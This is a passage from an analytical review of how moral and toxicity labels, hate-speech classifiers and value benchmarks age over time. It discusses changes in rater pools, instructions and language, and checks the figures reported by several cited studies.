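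Fatigue is easier to detect when questions have known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowdworker who sorted 200 images, with almost perfect accuracy for about the first 120 and a sharp decline after that. The worker passed only six of ten attention checks. Moral labels have no answer key, so detecting fatigue depends more on attention checks and response times.

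A third round of questions helps distinguish a changed view from an unsteady answer. Suppose a rater answers an item as if by tossing the same weighted coin each time. Of the answers that change between the first and second rounds, half will change back in the third, whatever the weighting. If the rater has instead settled on a new view, few or none will change back.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people in three rounds, six to eight days apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six different situations. Between the first two rounds, 8–20% of people reversed their judgment, depending on the situation. Those who had reversed were more likely to reverse again in the third round, with an odds ratio of 4.9, which means very roughly a third of reversed answers changed back. If noisy answers are like coin tosses, half of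 them would change back, so about two-thirds of the reversals were noise and the rest lasted at least a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that changes did not generally persist, which may be slightly too strong.

When asked directly, about 16% of people said they had changed their mind about at least one situation after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

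Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This should help, but people don't always know what drives their decisions. When asked how much each feature had mattered, participants in the steadiest groups gave answers that matched their actual choices least well. They reported weighing more features than they seem to have used.

### Different raters

A change of rater pool can look just like a change of norm. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, studied raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who labelled emotions on faces in videos. The videos, the platform and the labelling template were the same in each city. To compare two rounds of labels, Wong and colleagues pair each rater in one round with each rater in the other and calculate

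κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement on "contentment" was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them, which is no better than chance. A company that used one city in 2020 and the other in 2026 might have concluded that people's idea of contentment had completely changed.

κₓ can also be low because raters disagree within their own group. For "awe", agreement between raters in Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was also only 0.12. Wong and colleagues therefore divide κₓ by the geometric mean of the two within-group scores, which gives 0.69 for awe. A value near 1 means the second round matches the first about as well as the disagreement within each round allows. A low value means the rounds differ, but it doesn't show whether time or the choice of raters is responsible.

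Changing who is in a rater pool can raise or lower toxicity ratings. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. No single correction factor could therefore adjust for a pool that had gained or lost outsiders.

Matching raters on race isn't enough, either. In one part of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white and Black raters did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In another part, conservative raters found such posts more offensive than other raters did. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, by contrast, found that gender and race consistently helped to explain why raters disagreed in four data sets on toxicity and hate speech. A team that wants to compare its raters with a later group should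 therefore record their race, gender and politics.

### Different instructions

Even the layout of a labelling page affects the result. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Raters who saw both categories on one screen applied the hate-speech label 26.8% of the time. Raters who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language applied it 33.5% of the time. Across the five layouts, the share of offensive labels ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%.

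A team that redesigned its page in this way between two rounds would record a quarter more hate speech. Kern and colleagues call this "researcher-induced concept drift", at least when neither layout gives more accurate answers than the other.

The wording of the rules also matters, as Röttger and colleagues showed with their three sets of instructions. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers relabel texts from existing data sets under five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, and a catch-all for any of these. Agreement was low throughout and varied between repetitions. It varied least for "toxic" and the catch-all, so a broad definition may be easier to reuse years later. But the repetitions used different texts and sometimes different raters, so the definitions may not be the only reason agreement varied.

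In the same paper, a classifier trained on a hate-speech data set from 2017 matched 82% of the original labels on a sample of texts from that data set. New raters labeled the same texts using the data set's own definition of hate speech, and the classifier matched only 64% of their labels. Norms may have changed since 2017, but the raters and the rest of the instructions also changed, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the 18-point drop.

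### A sound way to relabel

To isolate a change of norm, a team has to hold everything else as constant as it can.

1. **Use the same items.** The team should draw them at random. If it picks comments that scored unusually high the first time, many will score lower the second time by chance alone.
2. **Use the same instructions.** That includes the definition, the examples, the order of the questions and the screen layout.
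3. **Match the rater pool.** The new raters should come from the same country and platform, with the same mix of age, gender, race and politics. The team can also recruit a fresh sample and weight it to the old mix.
4. **Add a retest group.** In each round, some raters label the same items again after two weeks. This measures how much answers change when norms have had no time to move.
5. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** The team should choose the method before it looks at the results.

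Suppose that 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic in the first round, and 45 of 100 different raters do so some years later. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.15 / 0.0698 ≈ 2.15

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% test. But if the team relabelled 200 comments and opinion had not changed on any of them, about ten would still pass. If 30 pass, as many as a third of those could be false alarms. False alarms also tend to cluster because the same raters usually label many comments, so one round might have none and another far more than ten.

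The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 200 comments, a change in any one must be significant at the 0.025% level, which requires a z of about 3.66. The fall from 60 to 45 is no longer significant; the comment would have to fall to about 34.

A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a team accepts. The team ranks the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed) from smallest to largest. It finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/200 and accepts every result up to that rank. A comment with a p-value of 0.032 would qualify only if at least 127 of the 200 comments had p-values about that low.

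If the original raters come back, the team can count how many switched their answers in each direction. The fall from 60 to 45 might consist of 15 people switching to "acceptable" and nobody switching the other way, which would almost never happen by chance. Or 45 people might have switched to "acceptable" and 30 the other way, and chance would produce an imbalance that large about one time in ten. McNemar's test compares these two counts, which is useful because random wavering tends to balance out, while a changed norm shifts answers in one direction.

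*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, used this test on hidden repeats. Two annotators gave each example a label, such as "annoying" or "not annoying". On 80 repeated examples, one annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which gives no sign of drift. The other switched to it twice and never away, too few changes to mean much. But on one set of papers, this second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Spreading each round over several days is therefore safer, so that one unusual day isn't mistaken for a trend.

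Reliable results for single comments require many raters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that 20 per comment were enough to link disagreement to groups of raters, but with 20 per round, the fall from 60% to 45% gives a z of only about 1. To detect a real fall of that size four times in five under the Bonferroni correction, a team would need about 440 raters per comment in each round, or 88,000 labels for 200 comments. A team could use fewer labels by grouping the comments in advance, such as all the jokes about disability, and testing the average change in each group. With ten groups, the required z falls from 3.66 to about 2.8, and each average draws on many more labels, but the team won't know which jokes people have changed their minds about.

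## How toxicity classifiers lose accuracy over time

Relabelling old posts can show whether people's judgments have changed, but most research on ageing toxicity classifiers instead tests them on posts written after their training data. These experiments have found losses in accuracy, some within months, though nearly all of them measure language change.

### Random and chronological tests

Developers usually split a data set at random to train and test a classifier, so the training and test posts come from the same months. A chronological split trains the classifier on the oldest posts and tests it on the newest. This is closer to real use, where every post is newer than the training data.

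Random splits inflate scores because one news story can produce thousands of similar posts, which end up in both the training and test data. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with models that detect online rumours in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*. On Chinese posts from 2016 to 2020, the language model BERT was right 92% of the time with a random split, but only 74% when it was trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. When it was trained on the newest posts and tested on older ones, it scored 90%, perhaps because old rumours come back. On an older data set, testing on newer posts gave higher scores than testing on older ones, but the random split still gave the highest score.

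Jin and colleagues compared the two splits on five abuse-detection data sets. They reported F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags). The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average the results for abusive and acceptable posts.

| Data set | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
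| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hate against minorities | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |

Longer periods mostly brought larger losses, though the Chinese data set lost less than a point over eight years.

The classifiers lost accuracy mainly because they missed more abuse. On the English tweets about sexism and racism, the best classifier's recall for abuse fell from 84% to 40%, while its precision rose from 83% to 88%. A moderator who looked only at the flagged tweets would have thought the classifier was improving.

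This comparison is imperfect because the two splits test the classifier on different posts, and the later ones may be easier or harder to classify for reasons unrelated to age. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a general-purpose chatbot model that they had not trained on the tweets. It scored seven points higher on the later English tweets than on the random test, probably because more of the later tweets contained swear words (8.4%, against 5.6%). Outdated training data may therefore reduce performance more than the table suggests.

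### How fast accuracy falls

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) avoided this problem by testing two classifiers on the same comments. The study used 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. One classifier trained only on comments from before the test period, which began in November 2019. The other trained on the same number of comments from all 20 months, excluding the test comments. Software chose and combined the best of 15 standard classifier types, which used counts of 3,000 common words and two-word phrases.

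The classifier trained on mixed data scored an F1 of 63.2 overall, and the one trained only on older data scored 59.0. The monthly results vary much more.

| Test month | Mixed training data | Older training data only | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 1.0 |
| March 2020 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 11.7 |
| June 2020 | 57.2 | 47.3 | 9.9 |

The gap stayed at about five points or less until February, then jumped when the pandemic reached Germany. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April but never in the older training data. Yearly retraining would have missed this jump, because the classifier's age mattered less than what happened in the news.

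In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 31 points on later blocks. It fell little or not at all on earlier blocks, perhaps because news coverage keeps using the vocabulary of older stories. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in how well language models predict ordinary text from different years. Testing a classifier on older data is therefore a poor way to estimate how well it will perform on newer data.

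In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) reported that two classifiers became much worse over time at detecting hateful Italian tweets about immigrants. They trained the classifiers on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on each month from September 2018 to February 2019. F1 for hateful tweets fell from 55.7 to 33.0 for AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, and from 54.0 to 25.6 for a support vector machine, an older type of model.

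However, the share of tweets that raters labelled hateful also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, and this lowers F1 even if the classifier works as well as before. Write π for the share of hateful tweets, r for recall and q for the share of acceptable tweets that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

In September, AlBERTo had a recall of 53.5% and a precision of 60%, so it wrongly flagged about 17% of the tweets that weren't hateful. With the same recall and false positive rate but only 8.6% hateful tweets, its precision would drop to about 23% and its F1 score to about 32. The measured F1 score was 33. The same calculation for the other model gives an F1 score of 25, compared with a measured 25.6. The fall in the share of hateful tweets is thus enough to explain both declines, although they have become a standard example of how quickly classifiers age. Florio and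 colleagues mention this fall as one factor among several.

### Which words cause the trouble

Jin and colleagues traced much of the largest drop in accuracy they found to an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. The words most closely associated with abuse included "sexist", "women" and "islam" in the earlier tweets, and the show's hashtag and the name of a contestant, Kat, in the later ones. The classifier missed a tweet whose author wanted to slap Kat's face with a spatula, but it flagged one about "bitchy blondes" on the same show.

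The show was a search term for that data set, so it takes up far more of the data than it would of an ordinary stream of tweets. The Chinese data set was collected with general search terms such as "feminism", which may be why it hardly aged. Some of the measured decay therefore comes from how researchers collect their posts.

New slang causes a similar problem, especially when it reuses an existing word. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) explains that a language model must work out the intended meaning from the context. Some people choose such words to evade moderation. A blocklist would also catch harmless uses of words like "gammon". Franzese and colleagues point out that the ambiguity lets writers deny any hostile meaning.

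Reclaimed slurs cause the opposite error. When members of a targeted group start using a slur among themselves in a friendly way, a classifier that learned the word as abuse will flag harmless posts. Word histories help less here because Franzese and colleagues drew their older examples from American newspapers published between 1770 and 1964, which rarely printed offensive language. Their method is therefore better at finding harmless words that became insults than insults that became harmless.

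Unlike ordinary slang, evasive wording changes in response to the classifier, so improving a filter can prompt the next change. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ordinary online comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection that includes posts people wrote to fool hate-speech models. It classified only 56% of the posts correctly. Their figures imply that about 55% of the posts were hateful, so flagging every post would have been almost as accurate. The two data sets also differ in other ways, so evasion may not be the only cause of the low accuracy.

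### Current language models and guard models

Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Many services now rely on guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which are language models trained to detect unsafe text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that guard models still need new data and retraining when the policy or subject area changes. Random splits can also make classifiers that detect malicious prompts look better than they are. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) cites work in which such classifiers scored better on a standard split than on a data set left out of training. Neither paper measures how a guard model's performance changes as its training data age.

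Tests that compare large language models' accuracy on posts from different periods are less common. OpenAssistant's good result on the later English tweets is only weak evidence that such models stay accurate over time, because its training text was newer than the tweets and may have included plenty about the cookery show. A fair test would use posts written after the model's training text ends.

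In 2026, Xin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on comments newer than its training data, though they used a small model based on a 2019 design. They trained it on older comments from news sites, then had it classify 6,500 comments from 2017. They had set its threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the older data, and it caught 84.5% of those from 2017, so by this measure it had lost very little accuracy.

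Even so, the share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points. The researchers' general measure of change in the text, which compares how often short sequences of letters occur, reached only 0.08, below their alarm threshold of 0.30. That threshold looks too high, since the measure reached only 0.28 even when they switched to the DynaHate dataset. But a general measure can easily miss a change in one kind of abuse, and the measures that did detect this change relied on human labels.

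### What the repairs achieve

Continued pretraining takes less effort than other repairs because it needs no new labels. Developers train a language model to predict missing words in recent text before they train it to classify posts. *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (Röttger, 2023) describes a 2021 test of this method by Röttger and Janet Pierrehumbert. They began with posts from Gab, a far-right social network, but had only a handful of labelled hateful posts for each month. They therefore switched to a related task with plentiful data, training BERT to identify which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from. The data covered 36 months from March 2017.

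The table gives average F1 scores for models trained on 2,000 or 20,000 labelled comments. Guessing would score 20.

| Unlabelled text for pretraining | Labelled comments | 2,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | All months | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Reddit news comments, all months | All months | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Reddit news comments, test month | All months | 39.0 | 43.8 |
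| Reddit news comments, all months | Test month | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| Reddit news comments, test month | Test month | 40.4 | 46.1 |

Extra text from Reddit helped, especially when labels were scarce, but whether that text came from the right month made almost no difference. The model got better at predicting names in the news, such as "Kavanaugh" when Brett Kavanaugh joined the US Supreme Court. But people in all five forums were discussing Kavanaugh, so his name did not help identify which forum a comment came from. Röttger expects recent text to help more when a new word appears mostly in hateful posts, such as the slurs against East Asians that spread during the pandemic.

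With 20,000 labels, using labels from the test month added about two points, but the benefit faded quickly. Without extra pretraining, models trained on one month's labels beat the all-months model by 5.1% in that month and by only 1.1% in the next. The smaller figure is more realistic because a moderation team always works with labels from the past. However, the all-months model was also trained on comments from after the test month, which is impossible for a real classifier, and a model with only old labels would have been easier to beat.

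Florio and colleagues found a larger benefit from recent labels. On tweets from February 2019, AlBERTo scored 58.7 (averaged over hateful and acceptable tweets) after training on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, and 67.9 after training on about 10,000 from the previous five months. Training on January's 2,000 tweets alone gave 67.3. Adding the old tweets to the recent ones lowered its score in four of the five months tested. The old tweets' age may not be the only reason they were less useful, because the older collection cut tweets off at 140 characters and the newer one kept them whole.

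Lifelong learning keeps updating the same model as new labels arrive. Xin and colleagues tried one such update, training a small set of added weights on 800 recent examples. In choosing the examples, they favoured toxic comments the model had missed, acceptable ones it had flagged, and borderline cases. Recall on the 2017 comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. With 800 examples chosen at random, half toxic and half acceptable, it rose to 85.0%.

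The advantage over random choice is uncertain because the paper also reports that the random update left *fewer* toxic comments undetected, which is impossible if both models took the same test and had the recall reported. On DynaHate, the targeted update raised recall from 71% to 85%, but average F1 stayed at 53. The reported figures imply that false alarms rose from about 63% of acceptable posts to about 71%, so the model had mostly become more likely to flag any post, toxic or not.

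The update also needed more than those 800 labels, because finding the toxic comments a model has missed requires knowing which comments are toxic. For DynaHate, the researchers used a labelled pool of 3,000 posts, half for choosing examples and half for setting the threshold. A model that learns repeatedly from new posts may get worse on old ones, so a team would also need to keep a labelled set of older posts for testing.

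One repair is to remove words tied to particular topics. Jin and colleagues did this with the English tweets, which reduced the loss from 12.9 points to 9.9 in the best-balanced version. But the classifier barely improved, as its score on later tweets rose by only 0.3 points. The loss shrank mainly because the score on the random split fell by 2.7 points, which made that score a more realistic estimate of performance on later tweets.

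Giving classifiers information about how words have changed is more promising. Jin and colleagues report that McGillivray's team improved detection by using a list of words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020, even with smaller and older training sets. This method needs no new labels for posts, but someone has to keep the list current. Franzese and colleagues' lexicon covers only words that already had a derogatory sense in Wiktionary and appeared in the historical newspapers, so it doesn't include newly invented terms or new uses that no editor has recorded. A policy prompt could include such a term as soon as a moderator notices it.

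### When people made the labels

The date of the labels limits what all these experiments can detect. Suppose people wrote the test posts at time t and raters labelled them at time L. The measured agreement is then

A = Σ P<sub>t</sub>(x) · P<sub>L</sub>(y = f(x) | x)

In most studies, the posts come from different periods, but the standards for labeling them hardly change because a single group of raters applies the views of one period to all of them. If society had become much less tolerant of sexist jokes between those periods, the scores would not reflect that change.

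| Study | Posts written | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues, English sexism and racism | 2013–2016 | Experts, in one project published in 2016 |
| Jin and colleagues, Chinese sexism | 2012–2020 | Three PhD students, in one project published in 2022 |
| Florio and colleagues, test tweets | 2018–2019 | One set of crowdworkers, by early 2020 |
| Röttger, Reddit comments | 2017–2020 | The forum's name, with no human judgment |
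| Xin and colleagues, news comments | Up to 2017 | Crowdworkers, mostly after the comment platform closed in 2017 |
| Justen and colleagues | 2018–2020 | Newspaper moderators, as each comment arrived |

The Chinese data set is the clearest case. Attitudes to sexism may well have changed over the eight years it covers, but the same three people judged posts from the whole period. The loss of less than a point shows that the language of sexism on one Chinese site stayed recognisable, but not whether people's standards for what counts as sexist had changed.

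Only the German labels could have reflected a change in standards, and its effect would be mixed with those of other changes. Moderators may have become stricter about comments on the pandemic, or the newspaper may have changed its rules. Justen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in general terms but consider changes in language and targets more likely. The many new words that appeared in March 2020 support their view, but settling the question would require labeling the same comments a second time.

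Labelling everything together can also introduce errors. Florio and colleagues suspect that the measured share of hateful tweets fell partly because the examples in the raters' instructions came from earlier years. If so, the raters missed new forms of hate for much the same reason the classifiers did.

To tell whether norms or language have changed, a team needs old posts with both their original labels and current ones, plus new posts with current labels. If the classifier fails on the old posts under the current labels, norms have probably changed, provided the raters and instructions are comparable. If it still does well on those posts but fails on new ones, the problem is language. Training on current labels can fix either problem, but without this comparison the team won't know whether the classifier has learned new words or a new standard.

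## How fixed value benchmarks age

Developers can retrain a toxicity classifier when it becomes outdated, but they keep a value benchmark's questions and labels fixed so that a score from 2026 should be comparable with one from 2020. Three things can undermine this comparison. The items may stop resembling the way people write, as in a hate-speech test that predates the insulting sense of "gammon". The labels may stop matching people's judgments, so that the benchmark marks a widely accepted answer as wrong. Scores may bunch near the top, or the items may leak into training data, so that a high score no longer distinguishes a good model from one that has memorised the answers.

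### Posts with dates

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran the most direct test of ageing items in *Hatevolution*. They asked 20 language models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Perspective API, to classify Reddit posts as "respectful" or "toxic". The posts were in English, came from a Singaporean data set and dated from 2017 to 2022.

Their main measure is time-sensitive F1:

time-sensitive F1 = (1/T) Σ F1<sub>t</sub>

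Here F1<sub>t</sub> is a model's score on posts from year t, averaged over hateful and acceptable posts, and T is the number of years. Each year counts equally, however many posts it contains. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.71. This average doesn't show the direction of change. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on acceptable posts stayed at about 0.74.

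Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones. However, the share of hateful posts also fell, which by itself lowers F1 on those posts, as in Florio and colleagues' study of Italian tweets.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the paper's scores. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, correctly identified no hateful posts in any year. If it called every post acceptable, its F1 on acceptable posts (F) depends only on the share of posts that were acceptable, which equals F/(2 − F). By this estimate, about 50% of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. GPT-4o's 2017 scores then imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 30% of acceptable ones. The last column below shows what its F1 would have been if those two rates had stayed the same.

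| Year | Hateful posts (estimate) | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | Expected F1 with unchanged rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The changing mix of posts accounts for about four-fifths of the fall. The rest seems to come from false alarms. On posts from 2022, GPT-4o still caught about 80% of the hateful ones but wrongly flagged about 36% of the acceptable ones, which doesn't fit the idea that it was missing new kinds of hate.

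### Sentences with new words

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in a pair mean the same, but one contains a word or meaning that became current between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not. Since the meaning stays the same, a model's verdict should too. The label-flip rate is the share of pairs on which it doesn't:

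label-flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(s₁) ≠ ŷ(s₂)]

N is the number of pairs, ŷ is the model's verdict, and the bracket is 1 when the verdicts on the two sentences differ and 0 when they match.

Six of the 20 models flipped on more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o flipped on 9.4%, and Perspective API, which also had the highest F1, flipped on only 2.9%. A low rate isn't always good, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never flips.

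The test provides more evidence about false alarms than about missed hate. Only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 of the pairs, are hateful, judging by the scores of models that called everything respectful. GPT-4o gave different labels to the two sentences in about 32 pairs, so at least a dozen of those pairs must have been harmless. The experiment also lacks a comparison in which an ordinary synonym replaces the original word, so some of the label changes may come from a general sensitivity to wording.

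### Whether older benchmarks still rank models correctly

A developer choosing between models mostly needs a benchmark to rank them correctly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings in their two experiments with their rankings on four static hate-speech benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

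| Static benchmark | Reported correlation with dated posts (90% interval) | Reported correlation with new words (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

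Every interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish either a positive or a negative link between static and time-sensitive rankings. The paper nevertheless describes a "clear misalignment" between the two kinds of test.

The reported correlations also don't match the scores that the paper lists for each model. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Applying it to the listed scores gives about 0.70 for HateCheck and the dated posts, 0.70 for Dynabench, 0.75 for HateXplain and 0.66 for the Implicit Hate Corpus. For F1 on the new-word sentences, the correlations run from 0.57 to 0.68. All eight are positive, with 90% intervals above zero. It isn't clear where the discrepancy comes from, but the paper's own scores suggest that models which do well on the old benchmarks mostly do well on dated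 posts too.

Much of this agreement comes from weak models that fail every test. Among the ten best models on the dated posts, the correlation with HateCheck is about −0.1, so HateCheck would have been little help in choosing between them. Three versions of RoBERTa that developers had trained on several rounds of posts written to fool hate-speech models take the top three places on HateCheck but only ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. The best of them on HateCheck scores 0.95 there and 0.59 on the Reddit posts, while GPT-4o scores 0.74 and 0.71. Training on text that resembles a benchmark can evidently raise a model's score on it without making the model much better at judging ordinary posts.

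### Where the reference labels come from

The *Hatevolution* experiments concern language, but benchmarks of moral judgment use plainer language, and the bigger risk for them is that people's answers have changed. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe most such benchmarks as attempts to predict P(j | q, π), the judgments j that a population π would give on a question q. A population gives its judgments at a particular time, but benchmark scores are rarely reported with that date. The table gives the year each set of answers became public, so the answers are at least that old.

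| Benchmark or data set | Public since | Whose answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral Machine (dilemmas about self-driving cars) | 2018 | Visitors to a public website |
| ETHICS | 2020 | Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and Reddit voters |
| Social Chemistry (how acceptable everyday actions are) | 2020 | Crowdworkers |
| Delphi's training judgments | 2021 | Crowdworkers |
| StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 2020 | Crowdworkers in the United States |

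Changing norms should make ETHICS outdated only slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues left out divisive topics and disputed scenarios, so most of its labels started with much more than majority support. In one scenario, a person knowingly leaves a shop with too much change, and opinion on that is unlikely to reverse soon. But these exclusions also mean that ETHICS can't show whether a model has kept up on questions where opinion is changing, such as the death penalty.

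Stereotype tests are more likely to become outdated as norms change. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that a statement's offensiveness depends on the individual reader, but that its culture and period determine whether it expresses a stereotype. A fixed list will therefore come to include stereotypes that have faded and omit newer ones. Relabelling the list is difficult too. The paper points out that as homophobia becomes less acceptable, people become reluctant to call a statement homophobic if they agree with it. A stricter norm might therefore lead some raters to apply the label less often. The paper recommends asking raters whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and recording offence separately.

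### What relabelling has shown

No well-known study has had a later group relabel ETHICS, the Moral Machine dilemmas or the main stereotype tests to find out whether norms had changed, though a smaller one may exist. The closest for Social Chemistry is *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which had 612 online volunteers judge 300 Social Chemistry items, selected partly for being controversial, and compared their answers with the original labels.

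The original labels correlated at 0.76 with the answers of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, and at 0.45 with those of people from Latin America. Delphi's predictions correlated with the English-speaking group's answers at 0.61, and GPT-4's at 0.74. These figures show whose views the labels resemble, but not whether anyone's views had changed, because the study had no earlier answers from comparable volunteers. However, the website kept collecting answers to the same items for more than a year, so comparing early and late volunteers could provide a modest test of norm change with almost no extra work.

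*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared toxicity labels from 2017, 2022 and 2023 on comments from news sites. It used Wong and colleagues' normalised agreement score, where a value near 1 means that two groups match well.

The 2017 raters scored 0.65 against a general group of 2022 raters, lower than the 0.80 to 0.84 among three groups of 2022 raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one neither. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the raters' background mattered more than the year. If time were the main cause of the gap, the 2023 raters should have resembled those from 2022 more than those from 2017. Instead, two panels of experienced annotators from 2023 scored 0.85 and 0.73 against the 2017 labels, and only 0.42 and 0.19 against the 2022 group. The 2023 data cover only 50 comments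 and ten raters, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are a good reason not to assume that every gap between old and new labels reflects social change.

*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth? (2021)* reports on a re-annotation of three toxicity data sets in which a text could receive several labels depending on its context. The result can show that the old labels were too simple, but it can't isolate the effect of time, because the labelling scheme changed too.

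### Tests tied to one survey wave

Benchmarks based on opinion surveys have better-documented dates. The World Values Survey has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, politics and ethics since 1981, in rounds called waves. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) uses the survey's data to build a World Values Benchmark, which compares the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers.

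Even a single wave covers several years. Wave 7 interviews took place in Argentina in 2017, Iran in 2020 and India in 2023. Comparing a model with wave 7 therefore means comparing it with answers from different years in different countries.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested how much the choice of wave matters. For each question they calculated

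alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options and W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps by which answers must move to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Suppose a question has four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If people split evenly between the first two options and the model splits its answer between the middle two, every answer must move one step, and alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

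GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched wave 7 better than waves 5 and 6, so the same model would score lower on a benchmark based on an older wave. Liu and colleagues tested this only in countries where the model matched people's opinions about as well as the worldwide average did. They appear to have picked those countries using wave 7 results, which would itself favour wave 7.

Models may not be fully up to date either. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would answer ten of the survey's questions. They placed the answers on a map of values with two axes, one running from traditional to secular and the other from a focus on survival to one on self-expression. When the prompt named a country but no year, each model's answer landed fairly close to that country's latest position. The researchers then identified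 the survey wave that each answer most resembled.

| Model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Countries where the latest wave fitted best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | about 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | about 57% |

These lag estimates are probably too high. A model's answers can't match a wave later than the latest one, so any random error in them counts as lag. Claude's answers were closest to the latest wave for 36% of countries, barely more than the roughly 30% expected from choosing a wave at random. However, all four models understated how far countries had moved. In the ten countries with a clear trend, they reproduced between 45% and 68% of the typical change.

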